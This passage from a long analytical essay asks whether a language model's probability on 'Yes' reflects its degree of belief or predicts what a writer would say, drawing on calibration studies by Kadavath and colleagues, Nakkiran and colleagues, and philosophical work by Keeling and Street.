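When c is 0, q is f, the share of people who hold the mistaken view. Wagner and Abend discuss a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth was flat. A model that reproduced the survey would give that answer about 10% of the time. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a probability of 10% just because 10% of people believe in it. They would prefer it to report that most people think the Earth is round and that a minority disagree despite the evidence.

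The formula also applies to the coin. Let p be the claim that the coin landed heads, so c = 0.7. For a writer who saw the toss and reports it, h = 1 and f = 0, so q = 0.7. A guesser who wants to be right always says "heads", so h, f and q are all 1. For a writer who guesses "heads" at random 70% of the time, h and f are both 0.7, so q is 0.7, the same as for the eyewitness, even though her answer has nothing to do with how the coin landed.

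### When the two readings give the same number

Setting q equal to c in the formula and rearranging gives

c·(1 − h) = (1 − c)·f.

The left side is the probability that p is true and the writer fails to affirm it, and the right side is the probability that p is false and she affirms it. The readings give the same number whenever these probabilities are equal, which can happen by chance. For example, with c = 0.9, h = 0.95 and f = 0.45, both sides are 0.045 and q is 0.9, though the writer affirms almost half of false claims. The readings agree for every value of c only if h = 1 and f = 0.

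The two readings can therefore agree. If a model predicts a writer who is always right and always honest, its prediction of what she will say matches its own degrees of belief, assuming it has any. Its uncertainty about what she will say comes only from its uncertainty about what is true.

Honesty isn't enough, however. If an honest writer has only the information the model has, and p is 70% likely on that information, she will say "yes" when she has to answer yes or no. The probability of that answer is 1, as it is for the coin guesser. Tuning a model to sound like an honest, helpful expert doesn't settle how much the expert knows. If she knows the answer, the probability on "Yes" should be close to c. If she knows only what the model has learned, it should be close to 0 or 1. Wagner and Abend's charge that researchers make a category error when they call tuned models overconfident depends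 on the second kind of writer, or something like her, being the right one to predict.

### Working back to the probability of the claim

If h and f are known, one can turn the formula round:

c = (q − f) ÷ (h − f).

For the ordinary writer, this is (0.67 − 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.9. For the popular error, it is (0.615 − 0.6) ÷ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.05. Both calculations recover the original probability that the claim is true, so a prediction of what people would say can contain that probability exactly.

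Wagner and Abend mention a case where this matters a good deal. Suppose many people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. If 60% of them say "yes", the claim is very likely true, because with 101 such judges the majority is right about 98% of the time. The 60% therefore badly understates the probability that "yes" is correct. The formula gives the same result, since these judges have h = 0.6 and f = 0.4, so a share of 0.6 gives c = 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. But if the judges have all read the same mistaken article, they are not independent. In that case f may be as high as 0.6, and the calculation no longer holds.

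The calculation fails completely when h equals f, because the denominator is then zero and q is the same whatever c is. This happens with the coin guesser, who would have said "heads" even if the coin had landed tails, and with anyone who repeats a slogan or says what an employer wants to hear regardless of the facts.

When h and f are close but not equal, small errors in estimating them produce larger errors in c. In the popular-error case, f is 0.6. If a researcher estimated it at 0.58, she would calculate c as 0.035 ÷ 0.32 = 0.11, more than double the true figure. A result below 0 or above 1 would at least show that her estimates of h and f were wrong. For most questions, nobody has measured h or f.

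Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, addresses a more general version of this problem. He treats a model's probabilities over phrases as a measurement and uses them to estimate probabilities over states of the world, such as whether a patient needs urgent care. In his example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, so the two phrases for the urgent state total 0.60. A further step, fitted on cases where the right probabilities are known from another source, might convert that 0.60 into a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent. The method works only if different states of the world lead to noticeably different language, which is the general form of the requirement that h and f differ.

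Dixon tested the method on two language models, using simulated cases for which he could calculate the exact probabilities. The method recovered these probabilities on new cases, and rewording the prompt made little difference, though the order of the evidence still mattered. This counts against the view that token probabilities are useless for estimating how likely events are. But the method estimates the probability that the evidence supports, and Dixon says he doesn't claim access to a model's "true belief". A method like this can correct a model that has misjudged the evidence, so its output may be more accurate than the model's own credence, if it has one.

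Wagner and Abend advise having the model write out a probability. They call this "the only theoretically sound method" in the abstract of the version of their paper that the machine learning conference ICML lists as *Position*. In the version dated May 2026, they call it "a theoretically sound method" in the abstract and make an exception in the introduction for a separate estimator trained for the purpose. The weaker claim is better, because token probabilities can give the probability of an event, but only when combined with information about the writers that the token probabilities don't supply.

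### An expert's paper

Text often gives a predictor evidence about the author and evidence about the world at the same time. A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist, gives an example of this in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. Imagine reading a paper by a Princeton physics professor who works in a field you know nothing about. Early on, the professor writes that the state of the art in simulation is something called the Neural Pseudospectral Method, or NPsM. (The field and the method are invented.)

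A reader can now expect the rest of the paper to treat NPsM as the best method, because a leading expert is unlikely to announce halfway through that something else has replaced it. The reader can also conclude that NPsM probably is the best method, since an expert would know, though this is much less certain. A language model needs the first conclusion to predict the rest of the paper, whether or not the second is true.

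A commenter objected that it is often hard to establish which method is best in a new field, and that a professor who works on NPsM has an incentive to talk it up. nostalgebraist agreed, but called this a flaw in the example, not in the point. The objection makes the difference between what a writer would say and what is true clearer, because a professor with that incentive will praise the method whether or not it deserves it.

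Suppose there is an 80% chance that NPsM is the best method, and that the professor will keep saying so with probability 0.99 if it is and 0.97 if it isn't. Then the formula gives q = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.986. In theory one could recover the 0.8 from q, but h and f differ by only 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in q would change c by 0.5. In practice, one can infer from the 0.986 only that authors tend to be consistent.

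The example matters for chatbots because they read their own output. During training, the professor's sentence comes from outside the model and gives it information about the world. When a model is writing the paper itself, the sentence may be there only because the program happened to draw it. If the model gave "NPsM" a probability of 0.3 as the name of the best method and the program drew it, the model is now continuing the text of a supposed expert who has said that NPsM is the best, and the probability that she will say so again may be close to 1. A person who was 30% confident in a guess would not become certain by hearing herself say it.

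nostalgebraist thinks that this is one reason why tuned models sound so sure of themselves and seldom take anything back. The post offers it as an argument and reports no experiment. One reply pointed to a sample of reasoning from o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems at length before answering, in which the model began to state a fact, broke off and worked it out instead. So a model can learn to write like someone who checks her own statements, and a predictor of that sort of writer would not simply repeat an early guess.

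The post also assumes, as does the formula by including c, that a model has some sense of the "latent actual truth" behind all the texts it has seen, besides its sense of what a particular person would say. But being able to write q in terms of c doesn't show that a network calculates it that way. A value of 0.67 could come from c = 0.9 and the ordinary writer above, or from c = 0.67 and a writer who is always right. It could also come from a network that has learned how often people say "yes" to such questions and has no probability for the claim.

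Using more than one kind of writer would help to tell these apart. Suppose that an expert affirms true claims 98% of the time and false ones 2% of the time. With c = 0.9, a model should put 0.884 on the expert's "Yes" and 0.67 on the ordinary writer's, and solving for c from either number gives 0.9. If the numbers for many kinds of writer gave the same c, that would be some evidence that the model had a single estimate of the claim's truth and adjusted it for each writer. The evidence would be weaker if c always came out at 0 or 1, because a model that had only learned how often each kind of writer says "Yes" to a true claim would put 0.98 and 0.7 on their answers, and both give c = 1.

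## The case that neither reading is yet justified

Keeling and Street conclude that nobody has yet justified treating a model's probability on "Yes" as its degree of belief. Their objections to the credence reading don't establish the writer reading. In its weak form, the writer reading is only that the number estimates how likely a token is to come next, which Keeling and Street accept as a description of what a language model computes. In its stronger form, it is that the model works out what a writer knows and wants, and predicts the writer's answer from that. This is a claim about how the network works internally, and it doesn't follow from the fact that training favours good predictions.

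### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they describe a model's confidence. One could object that the researchers only want a useful number and use "confidence" as a technical label for it. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers say they want honest models. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, for example, warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted calibrated numbers. But if researchers do mean these descriptions literally and models have no credences, then all the descriptions are false, even if the numbers are useful.

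Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, of the same kind as a person's but realised in a computer. They set aside the economists' definition of a credence as a figure calculated from someone's choices. Researchers hope to learn about a model's processing from its credences, but a figure calculated afterwards from its choices plays no part in that processing.

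Keeling and Street then consider whether credences are the best explanation of what models can do. They give no weight to a model's reports of confidence, because a system trained to imitate human language might produce such reports without having any credences. Spatial reasoning is a more promising case. A model can find its way around a simulated space using text commands such as "move left", and then describe the space. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language, and Keeling and Street think more work is needed to show that credences are the better explanation.

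Other evidence comes from probes, which are small separate networks trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, but Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't show that the internal state is a belief. A probe could succeed in the same way if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims. That seems far-fetched, but they also point out that a belief-like state might mark claims only as true or false. This is a more serious problem for the credence reading, which needs degrees of belief.

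The contrast between credences and statistical patterns may be too sharp, since keeping track of which claims are true can help a network predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a text-predicting network to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

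Keeling and Street have since gone a little further. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), written with Grzankowski and others, they propose as a working hypothesis that language models can have mental states and sometimes do. These states meet a functional or representational definition of belief, for example, but may lack the experience that goes with belief in people. Even if the hypothesis is right, we still wouldn't know how strongly a model believes something, or how to find out from its token probabilities.

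### From the probability of "Yes" to a credence

Suppose that a model does have credences. Keeling and Street say that we then need a bridge principle, a rule linking the probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model puts 0.45 on "Yes", 0.05 on "Absolutely", 0.10 on "No", 0.30 on "Probably" and 0.10 on irrelevant words such as "triangle". (The figures are invented.)

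The three principles they consider match the steps in calculating the assent ratio. The simple principle uses the probability of "Yes" alone, here 0.45. The additive principle adds the probability of "Absolutely", which gives 0.50. The normalised principle has the same form as the assent ratio and gives 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83.

Keeling and Street therefore agree with Hofweber and colleagues about synonyms and irrelevant replies, but not about "Probably". Keeling and Street argue that if "Yes" and "No" count because they express attitudes to the claim, then "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" should count for the same reason.

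Hofweber and colleagues want to test hedges against credences, which is a good reason to look for a measure that doesn't depend on hedges. But this doesn't show that the ratio of the remaining replies is the credence. Their way of separating the assent from the rest of "I am quite sure that p" also works less well for "perhaps" or "unlikely", which contain no assent.

One could try to include the hedges by giving each reply a value and taking an average. If "Yes" and "Absolutely" count as 1, "Probably" as 0.75 and "No" as 0, the average over the relevant replies is 0.81. But people say "yes" and "no" without being certain, and if these words count as 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.76. Keeling and Street object that the probability of a word and the attitude it expresses are two separate scales, with no obvious way to combine them. On the first set of values, a model that always answers "Probably"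 gets 0.75, and so does one that contradicts itself by answering "Yes" three times in four and "No" otherwise.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model hedges. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, including the hedges can change the assent ratio by at most their share of the relevant probability. That share is a third in the Fincher example, but if it were 1%, the ratio would change by at most 0.01. The objection is therefore strong against a general definition of credence but weak against using the ratio for a model that nearly always answers "Yes" or "No".

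Keeling and Street's principles are also strong claims, since each one sets the credence equal to a number. The problem of hedges is much less serious for the weaker claim that a higher assent ratio is evidence of a higher credence.

### Rewording the question and changing the settings

The assent ratio doesn't answer the objection that a model's probabilities depend on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street report that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. If the probability is the credence, the model has two credences in one claim. Hofweber and colleagues always ask "Is it the case that p?", but one could just as consistently ask "Is it true that p?" and get a different number. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that a model can base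 its answer on anything in the prompt, or anything left out of it, so clever prompting alone can't reveal what the model believes.

The number also depends on a setting called temperature, which the user can change. If x is the score that the network gives a token, the token's probability is

p = exp(x/T) ÷ Σ exp(x/T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. A low temperature moves probability towards the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose that at T = 1 a model puts 0.8 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No". At T = 0.5, the probability of "Yes" is 0.94, and at T = 2 it is 0.67. The network hasn't changed, so its credences presumably haven't either. Keeling and Street allow a reply here, which is to use the temperature at which the model was trained, normally 1.

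Asking the same question many times doesn't avoid these problems. Keeling and Street give the example of a model that answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, from which a researcher might infer a confidence of about 95%. They think this method could work if the researcher samples from all the tokens at the training temperature, but nobody has explained why a model's credences should be reflected in how often it gives each answer. For one-token answers, these frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of trials grows, so it is odd that Keeling and Street are somewhat more hopeful about the frequencies than about the probabilities.

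### What a belief-like representation would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state inside a model should meet, at least to a good degree, to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the network because they think a model's behaviour reveals too little. One can find out which of two events a person thinks likelier by letting her choose which one would win her a dollar, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. An output probability isn't the kind of internal state they have in mind, but one can still judge it against each condition.

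Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about claims on which the model ought to have true beliefs. The token probabilities of many models would do well by this standard, and the best evidence is the calibration of base models. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that, on any set of settled facts, "true" will coincide with other properties, such as "true and believed by most Westerners". For a token probability, the obvious alternative to "true" is "what a writer would affirm", so accuracy on settled facts doesn't favour the credence reading over the writer reading.

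Coherent probabilities follow the rules of probability and stay the same when a claim is reworded, so token probabilities that change with the wording are not coherent. Even perfect coherence wouldn't establish that token probabilities are degrees of belief, because, as Levinstein and Herrmann show, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed also follows the rules.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work for every subject. The assent ratio can be computed the same way for every subject, since one can ask "Is it the case that p?" about anything. If the writer reading is right, however, the ratio's meaning varies by subject. A ratio of 0.6 could go with a popular myth that is almost certainly false or with a claim about an obscure date that is probably true.

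The use condition is the hardest for an output probability to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to use the representation in working out its next-token probabilities. The probability of "Yes" is one of those probabilities, so it can't also be an earlier step in producing them. The network also doesn't normally receive the number on its next pass. It receives only the word that the program drew, so a "Yes" drawn at 0.55 gives it the same input as one drawn at 0.99. The probability could still be a good measure of some internal state that does meet the condition, but a defender of the credence reading should claim no more than that for it.

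### Using the number without settling what it is

The best reply to all this is that a confidence score can be useful whether or not it is a credence. Suppose a publisher has a model check the dates in manuscripts, and a person reviews every answer with a score below 0.9. If 95% of the other answers have turned out to be right, the publisher has a good reason to rely on the score. Keeling and Street grant that if one only wants calibrated estimates, it doesn't matter whether they reflect credences. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reliable estimates of uncertainty can sometimes justify trusting a system without looking inside it.

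This reply is right about manuscripts like the past ones that supplied the publisher's evidence, but it may not hold for other kinds, such as a collection of popular legends. If the score is a forecast of what people write, it could be high for exactly the dates that people get wrong. If it is a degree of belief, there is less reason to expect errors on those dates in particular, and the publisher should worry more about subjects on which the model has little information. Because the two readings imply different errors, anyone who wants to use the score on new material has a practical reason to find out which is right.

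### What a sceptic could accept as evidence

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing models on chances that the prompt itself fixes. In their example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, so the right credence that the ball is purple is 0.4. They propose this as a test for probes, but it can also be used on the assent ratio if the prompt makes clear that nobody has seen the ball. On the credence reading, the ratio should be about 0.4. On the writer reading, it should be close to 0, because a writer who has to answer yes or no and wants to be right would say "No" every time. A result of 0.4 wouldn't be conclusive, since some people guess in proportion to the odds, but a result near 0 would show that the ratio isn't the credence.

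A model's decisions could also provide evidence. Smolin and Wilder included them when they tested whether one hidden number predicts a model's answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a player has to work out who the werewolf is, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They gave the model each case with 16 different instructions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For highly capable models, the number inferred from some of the answers put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case brought no detectable improvement.

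This partly answers the objection about wording. Keeling and Street say that combining answers to differently worded questions would need its own justification, and successfully predicting new answers provides one. However, the bets were hypothetical, and Smolin and Wilder used sampled answers, not token probabilities. Whether the results should satisfy a sceptic also depends on what she thinks a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them, along with desires and rationality, predicts its actions well enough. Keeling and Street want a state that causes the actions, and establishing that requires intervening on the network.

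In an example of such an intervention from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. Researchers then alter the internal state that seems to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it represents the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

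The same experiment could help decide between the two readings if researchers also recorded the probability of "Yes" when they asked whether umbrellas keep people dry. On the credence reading, switching the internal state from fully false to fully true should move that probability from about 0 to about 1. On the writer reading, the change depends on the writer. If the writer affirms true claims 70% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, the probability should move only from 0.4 to 0.7. The prompt would have to suggest a writer who is sometimes wrong or dishonest, because the two predictions are the same for a perfectly informed and honest writer. Researchers would also need a way to tell when the internal state is fully true or fully false, which is difficult as long as they don't know how a model represents truth.

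## What the calibration of base models shows

Checking a model's calibration takes only its token probabilities and an answer key, so it is easier than altering the network's internal states in a controlled way. Base models are often well calibrated, although nobody trained them to report how sure they are. This looks like good evidence that token probabilities are degrees of belief, because a sensible believer's confidence should match how often she is right.

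### Lettered options

The best-known result comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and on four other sets of questions. A typical prompt contained the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", listed Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson as options A, B and C, and ended with "Answer:". They measured the model's confidence in an option by the probability it gave to that option's letter.

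In this format the largest models were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues plot the calibration errors but don't state the values in the text, so only comparisons are possible here. Larger models had smaller errors in almost all cases. Adding five random questions from the same test to the prompt, with their answers, also reduced the error, though it was typically small without them. Calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the whole answer, because the probability is then split among different wordings of the same answer.

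Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

The effect of the worked examples is easier to explain on the writer reading. Five solved questions give little information about who the first president was, but they do suggest that the writer of this text has the right answers. A model predicting an exam candidate's answers should give some probability to the mistakes candidates make, while a model predicting an answer key should give each option the probability that it is correct, which is what calibration requires. A defender of the credence reading can reply that the examples only make the task clearer, as a practice question does for a person. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

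Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix this.

Suppose a model puts 0.8 on Washington and 0.2 on the other options together. Someone with those degrees of belief who learns that "none of the above" has replaced Washington should put 0.8 on "none of the above". But the model never sees the original question, and a person may recognise the right answer in a list without being able to rule out the others. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, this could account for the lower accuracy but not the poor calibration, since someone who can't rule out the other options should be less sure. The result fits no better with the view that the probabilities predict what a writer would say,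 because a good predictor should have learned from 20 solved questions how often this answer sheet gives "none of the above" as the answer.

The models did much better on True/False questions. Kadavath and colleagues took each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked the models separately whether each was true or false. This is closer to asking for a credence, since the model evaluates a single answer without comparing it with others. The largest model was very well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

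Kadavath and colleagues say that if these probabilities are calibrated, they indicate "whether the model believes a response is valid". But in listing their work's limitations, they describe training on text as a form of human imitation and say that their analysis doesn't distinguish between "the truth" and "what humans say". The first remark goes further than their evidence, because a model that forecasts which answer people would mark as correct would produce the same charts.

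### Answers in the model's own words

People usually ask questions without lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured calibration on such open questions by sampling. They drew 50 answers to each question from the model and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" went together. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's semantic confidence is 0.7. The answer counts as correct if the largest group matches the answer key.

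Like the assent ratio, semantic confidence pools replies that mean the same thing. Counting samples avoids listing the replies in advance, but someone still has to group them by meaning. For answers in full sentences, Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to do this. Fifty samples also give only a rough estimate for any one question. If the true share is 0.7, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.06.

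They used four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models. GSM8K contains school word problems in arithmetic, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition mathematics. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and included both base and tuned versions. Each prompt contained five worked examples that led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the mathematics, by reasoning step by step. The combinations of dataset, model and prompt style gave more than 650 evaluations.

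Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence, but many tuned models weren't. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

This differs from Kadavath and colleagues' finding that calibration improves with size. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the earlier work measured calibration differently, using the probabilities of single tokens in multiple-choice questions. Lettered options may be harder for small models because the model must connect an answer with its letter. A model that is bad at this will be miscalibrated even if it would have been calibrated when answering in its own words.

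### Why predicting text produces calibration

Base models learn only to predict text, so their calibration on whole answers needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by asking when a simple change to a model would lower its log loss.

Take all the questions on which the model's semantic confidence is s, and suppose that its favoured answer matches the reference answer on a share a of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by e^τ, where τ is a number we choose, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1 again. The average log loss changes by

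ΔL = ln(s·e^τ + 1 − s) − a·τ.

The first term comes from the rescaling, which affects every question. The second comes from the questions where the favoured answer is the reference answer, because its probability is multiplied by e^τ. At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is s − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the slope is 0.1, so a negative τ lowers the loss. The best τ multiplies the probability of the favoured answer by 0.64 before rescaling, which reduces the model's confidence to 60% and the loss by 0.023 per question. If the model were 60% confident to begin with, the slope would be zero and no change in τ would lower the loss.

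Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if moving probability towards or away from its favoured answer, by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer, would never lower its loss. They also prove that a model that nearly meets one condition nearly meets the other.

Applying the theorem to real models requires assuming that training on text makes all the easy improvements. The account is offered as a conjecture, with partial proofs for the steps beyond the theorem. Kalai and colleagues use a similar argument for a simpler measure of calibration. They rescale the probability of every string above a fixed threshold and show that the slope of the loss equals the model's calibration error at that threshold.

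The assumption also helps explain why image classifiers trained with log loss are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues say that developers of language models watch the loss on text kept out of training and stop before it rises. People who train image classifiers care about the number of mistakes, so they often keep training while the loss on new images gets worse. This can leave an easy improvement in loss, and with it a gap between confidence and accuracy.

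### Why reasoning step by step made base models underconfident

A language model can't directly scale the probability of a whole answer, because it produces text one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of possible first tokens, based on how likely each one is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration when a model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer, even if it can't identify the correct one.

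They tested this condition on the arithmetic problems, using base models of five sizes from one family, Qwen2.5. For each model and style of answer, they added a small set of trainable weights and trained the network to give the final answer immediately, with the same spread of answers as the model's own 50 samples. Where this training succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The training went badly for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's full sentences, which were also the cases with large calibration errors. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. It still supports the theory, and unusually, it predicts calibration without using an answer key.

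In one of the arithmetic problems, Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow, which is 42. Suppose a base model reasons step by step and answers 42 in 30 of 50 attempts. In the other 20 it makes various mistakes, such as forgetting to halve and answering 84. Its semantic confidence in 42 is 0.6, although 42 is by far its most common answer. If the same thing happens on most problems, the model's most common answers are almost always right, but its confidence in them is only about 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in base models that reasoned step by step about the arithmetic problems.

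The 0.6 frequency of 42 fits neither reading. A person who worked out the problem 50 times and got 42 in 30 of them, with the rest scattered, would be nearly certain of 42. An answer sheet would give 42 almost every time, so a good prediction of the sheet would also give 42 a probability close to 1. The 0.6 measures how often one attempt gets through the reasoning without a slip. The frequency of answers is therefore not a good measure of the model's credence in 42 here, even though it gives calibrated figures when the model answers directly.

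### Calibrated to the answer key

In both the theorem and the experiments, calibration is relative to a recorded answer. In the theorem, that answer is whatever continuation the data contain, and it doesn't have to be true. If the data repeat a mistake, a model with no easy improvement left is calibrated to the mistake.

This matters most on questions that many people get wrong. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and its answer key repeats a popular error on 10 of them. Suppose also that one model predicts the key, while another outputs its credences, which are calibrated to the truth. Both assign a probability of 0.95 to every answer they favour.

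The predictor agrees with the key on 95 questions. If its disagreements with the key are spread evenly, it agrees on average with 85.5 of the key's 90 correct answers and 9.5 of its 10 wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, disagreeing with a wrong answer means being right, so the predictor gives the true answer to 85.5 + 0.5 = 86 questions. The reporter of credences gives the true answer to 95 and, by the same calculation, agrees with the key on 86.

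| Model | Confidence | Agrees with the key | Right in fact | Calibration error against the key | Calibration error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of the key | 0.95 | 95 | 86 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Reporter of credences | 0.95 | 86 | 95 | 0.09 | 0 |

A researcher who has only the key would call the predictor perfectly calibrated and the reporter of credences overconfident. In general, if the key is wrong on a share e of the questions and the model's confidence is p, the two ways of scoring differ by

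e × (2p − 1).

With e = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the difference is 0.09. If the key repeats popular errors on only 1% of questions, the difference is 0.009, which is too small to notice in most experiments. Both readings therefore predict good calibration on a test with a nearly perfect key.

Good calibration on a test whose answer key contains many popular errors would fit the writer reading better than the credence reading. It wouldn't refute the credence reading, though, because the model could believe the same errors. Refuting it would require evidence that the model had the correct information and gave the popular answer anyway.

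In the opposite case, the answer key is right where common text is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The theory strictly applies only to data like the model's training text, and TruthfulQA doesn't resemble a base model's training text in the way the theory requires. They argue that this text is so large and varied that it probably includes something like their four datasets. That is reasonable for trivia and school arithmetic, where the people who write down answers are mostly right. But for the same reason, those datasets are poor places to look for a difference between what is true and what people write.

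Calibration also can't show that a number is the model's credence, because credences needn't be calibrated. People, for example, are often overconfident. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 in each of a set of answers but gives the corresponding tokens a probability of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are right. The token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they aren't the model's credences.

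### What calibration says about a single answer

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it doesn't show that any one probability in the set is right. In the invented test, the predictor of the key is actually right on 86% of its answers. That average doesn't show that it is right on 95% of the 90 ordinary questions and only 5% of the 10 popular errors. When it gives a probability of 0.95 to its answer on one of the popular errors, that answer is almost certainly wrong.

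Calibration can be tested within each kind of question as well as overall. On Nakkiran and colleagues' account, a model should be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can easily tell them apart and predict its own answers on each. But calibration is still measured against the reference answers. A model that could recognise popular errors as a group would adjust its confidence on them to match what the text says about them, so checking calibration within smaller groups doesn't by itself make truth the standard instead of text.

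A model's probabilities can also be well calibrated but carry very little information, as when it puts 0.5 on "Yes" for every question in a test where half the answers are "Yes". *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) adjusted the temperature of two language models to correct their overconfidence, which cut their calibration errors to between 0.035 and 0.068. But one of them, Jais, then had nearly the same confidence on almost every question, close to its overall rate of correct answers. A correct answer got a higher probability than a wrong one only 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the probabilities would be little help in deciding which of its medical answers to trust.

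A calibrated model may also state falsehoods, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well should state some even under ideal conditions. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and a model has to complete "She was born on". The author of such a sentence usually knows the date, so a good predictor gives each of the 365 days a probability of about 1/365. That is also a sensible credence for someone who has no information, so the two readings agree. But when the program draws a date, the reader sees one definite birthday, almost certainly false, with no sign of how low its probability was. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

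### What each side can make of the results

Treating token probabilities as predictions of what a writer would say explains the calibration of base models more simply, because it requires no assumption about beliefs. People who write down answers to trivia questions or school problems usually know the answers, so a model that predicts these people well will be calibrated against the answer key. If this explanation is right, calibration should fail where the reference answers differ from what people write.

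Wagner and Abend list Kadavath and colleagues' paper among those that treat output probabilities as confidence, and they call these papers' general finding that language models are poorly calibrated unsurprising. That may be true of tuned models, but Kadavath and colleagues' main finding is that large base models are well calibrated. Wagner and Abend don't make full use of this result, though their theory can explain it if the writer whom a base model predicts already knows the answer.

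The best evidence for the credence reading comes from arithmetic. The answer to a sum doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and many of the problems are unlikely to appear word for word in the training text, so a model can't just copy how often people gave each answer. Yet when a base model answers these problems directly, its semantic confidence still matches how often it is right, however it words the answer. To predict the answer to a new sum, the network has to do at least part of the sum, and its confidence has to reflect how reliably it can do so. The network must therefore carry information about how likely the answer is to be true, which is a good part of what a credence does.

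Defenders of the credence reading can also cite Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. If a model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token, it has information about its own uncertainty that goes beyond the choice of the next word. But the theory requires only that the model predict its own answers, which a network could do without representing any answer as true. The experiment with added weights shows that a little further training makes the prediction available, but not that the original network uses it.

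Defenders of the credence reading can therefore claim that base models contain information about what is true, and that it shows up in their output probabilities when the supposed writer is well informed. The stronger form of the writer reading is compatible with this claim, so to decide between the two readings we need to test whether the probability changes when the supposed writer is badly informed.

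## Whether the probability follows the writer when the facts stay the same

If the probability on an answer is a prediction of what a writer would say, it should change when the supposed writer changes, even if nothing else does. A degree of belief should stay the same, just as someone who thinks cracking your knuckles is harmless doesn't become less sure when they hear that a superstitious person is filling in a questionnaire about it.

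### Questions that many people get wrong

A typical writer and a well-informed believer agree on most questions, so a researcher has to find questions on which they differ. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Nothing in particular happens, but GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the training text. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem instead comes from learning the text badly, and a larger model should make fewer such mistakes.

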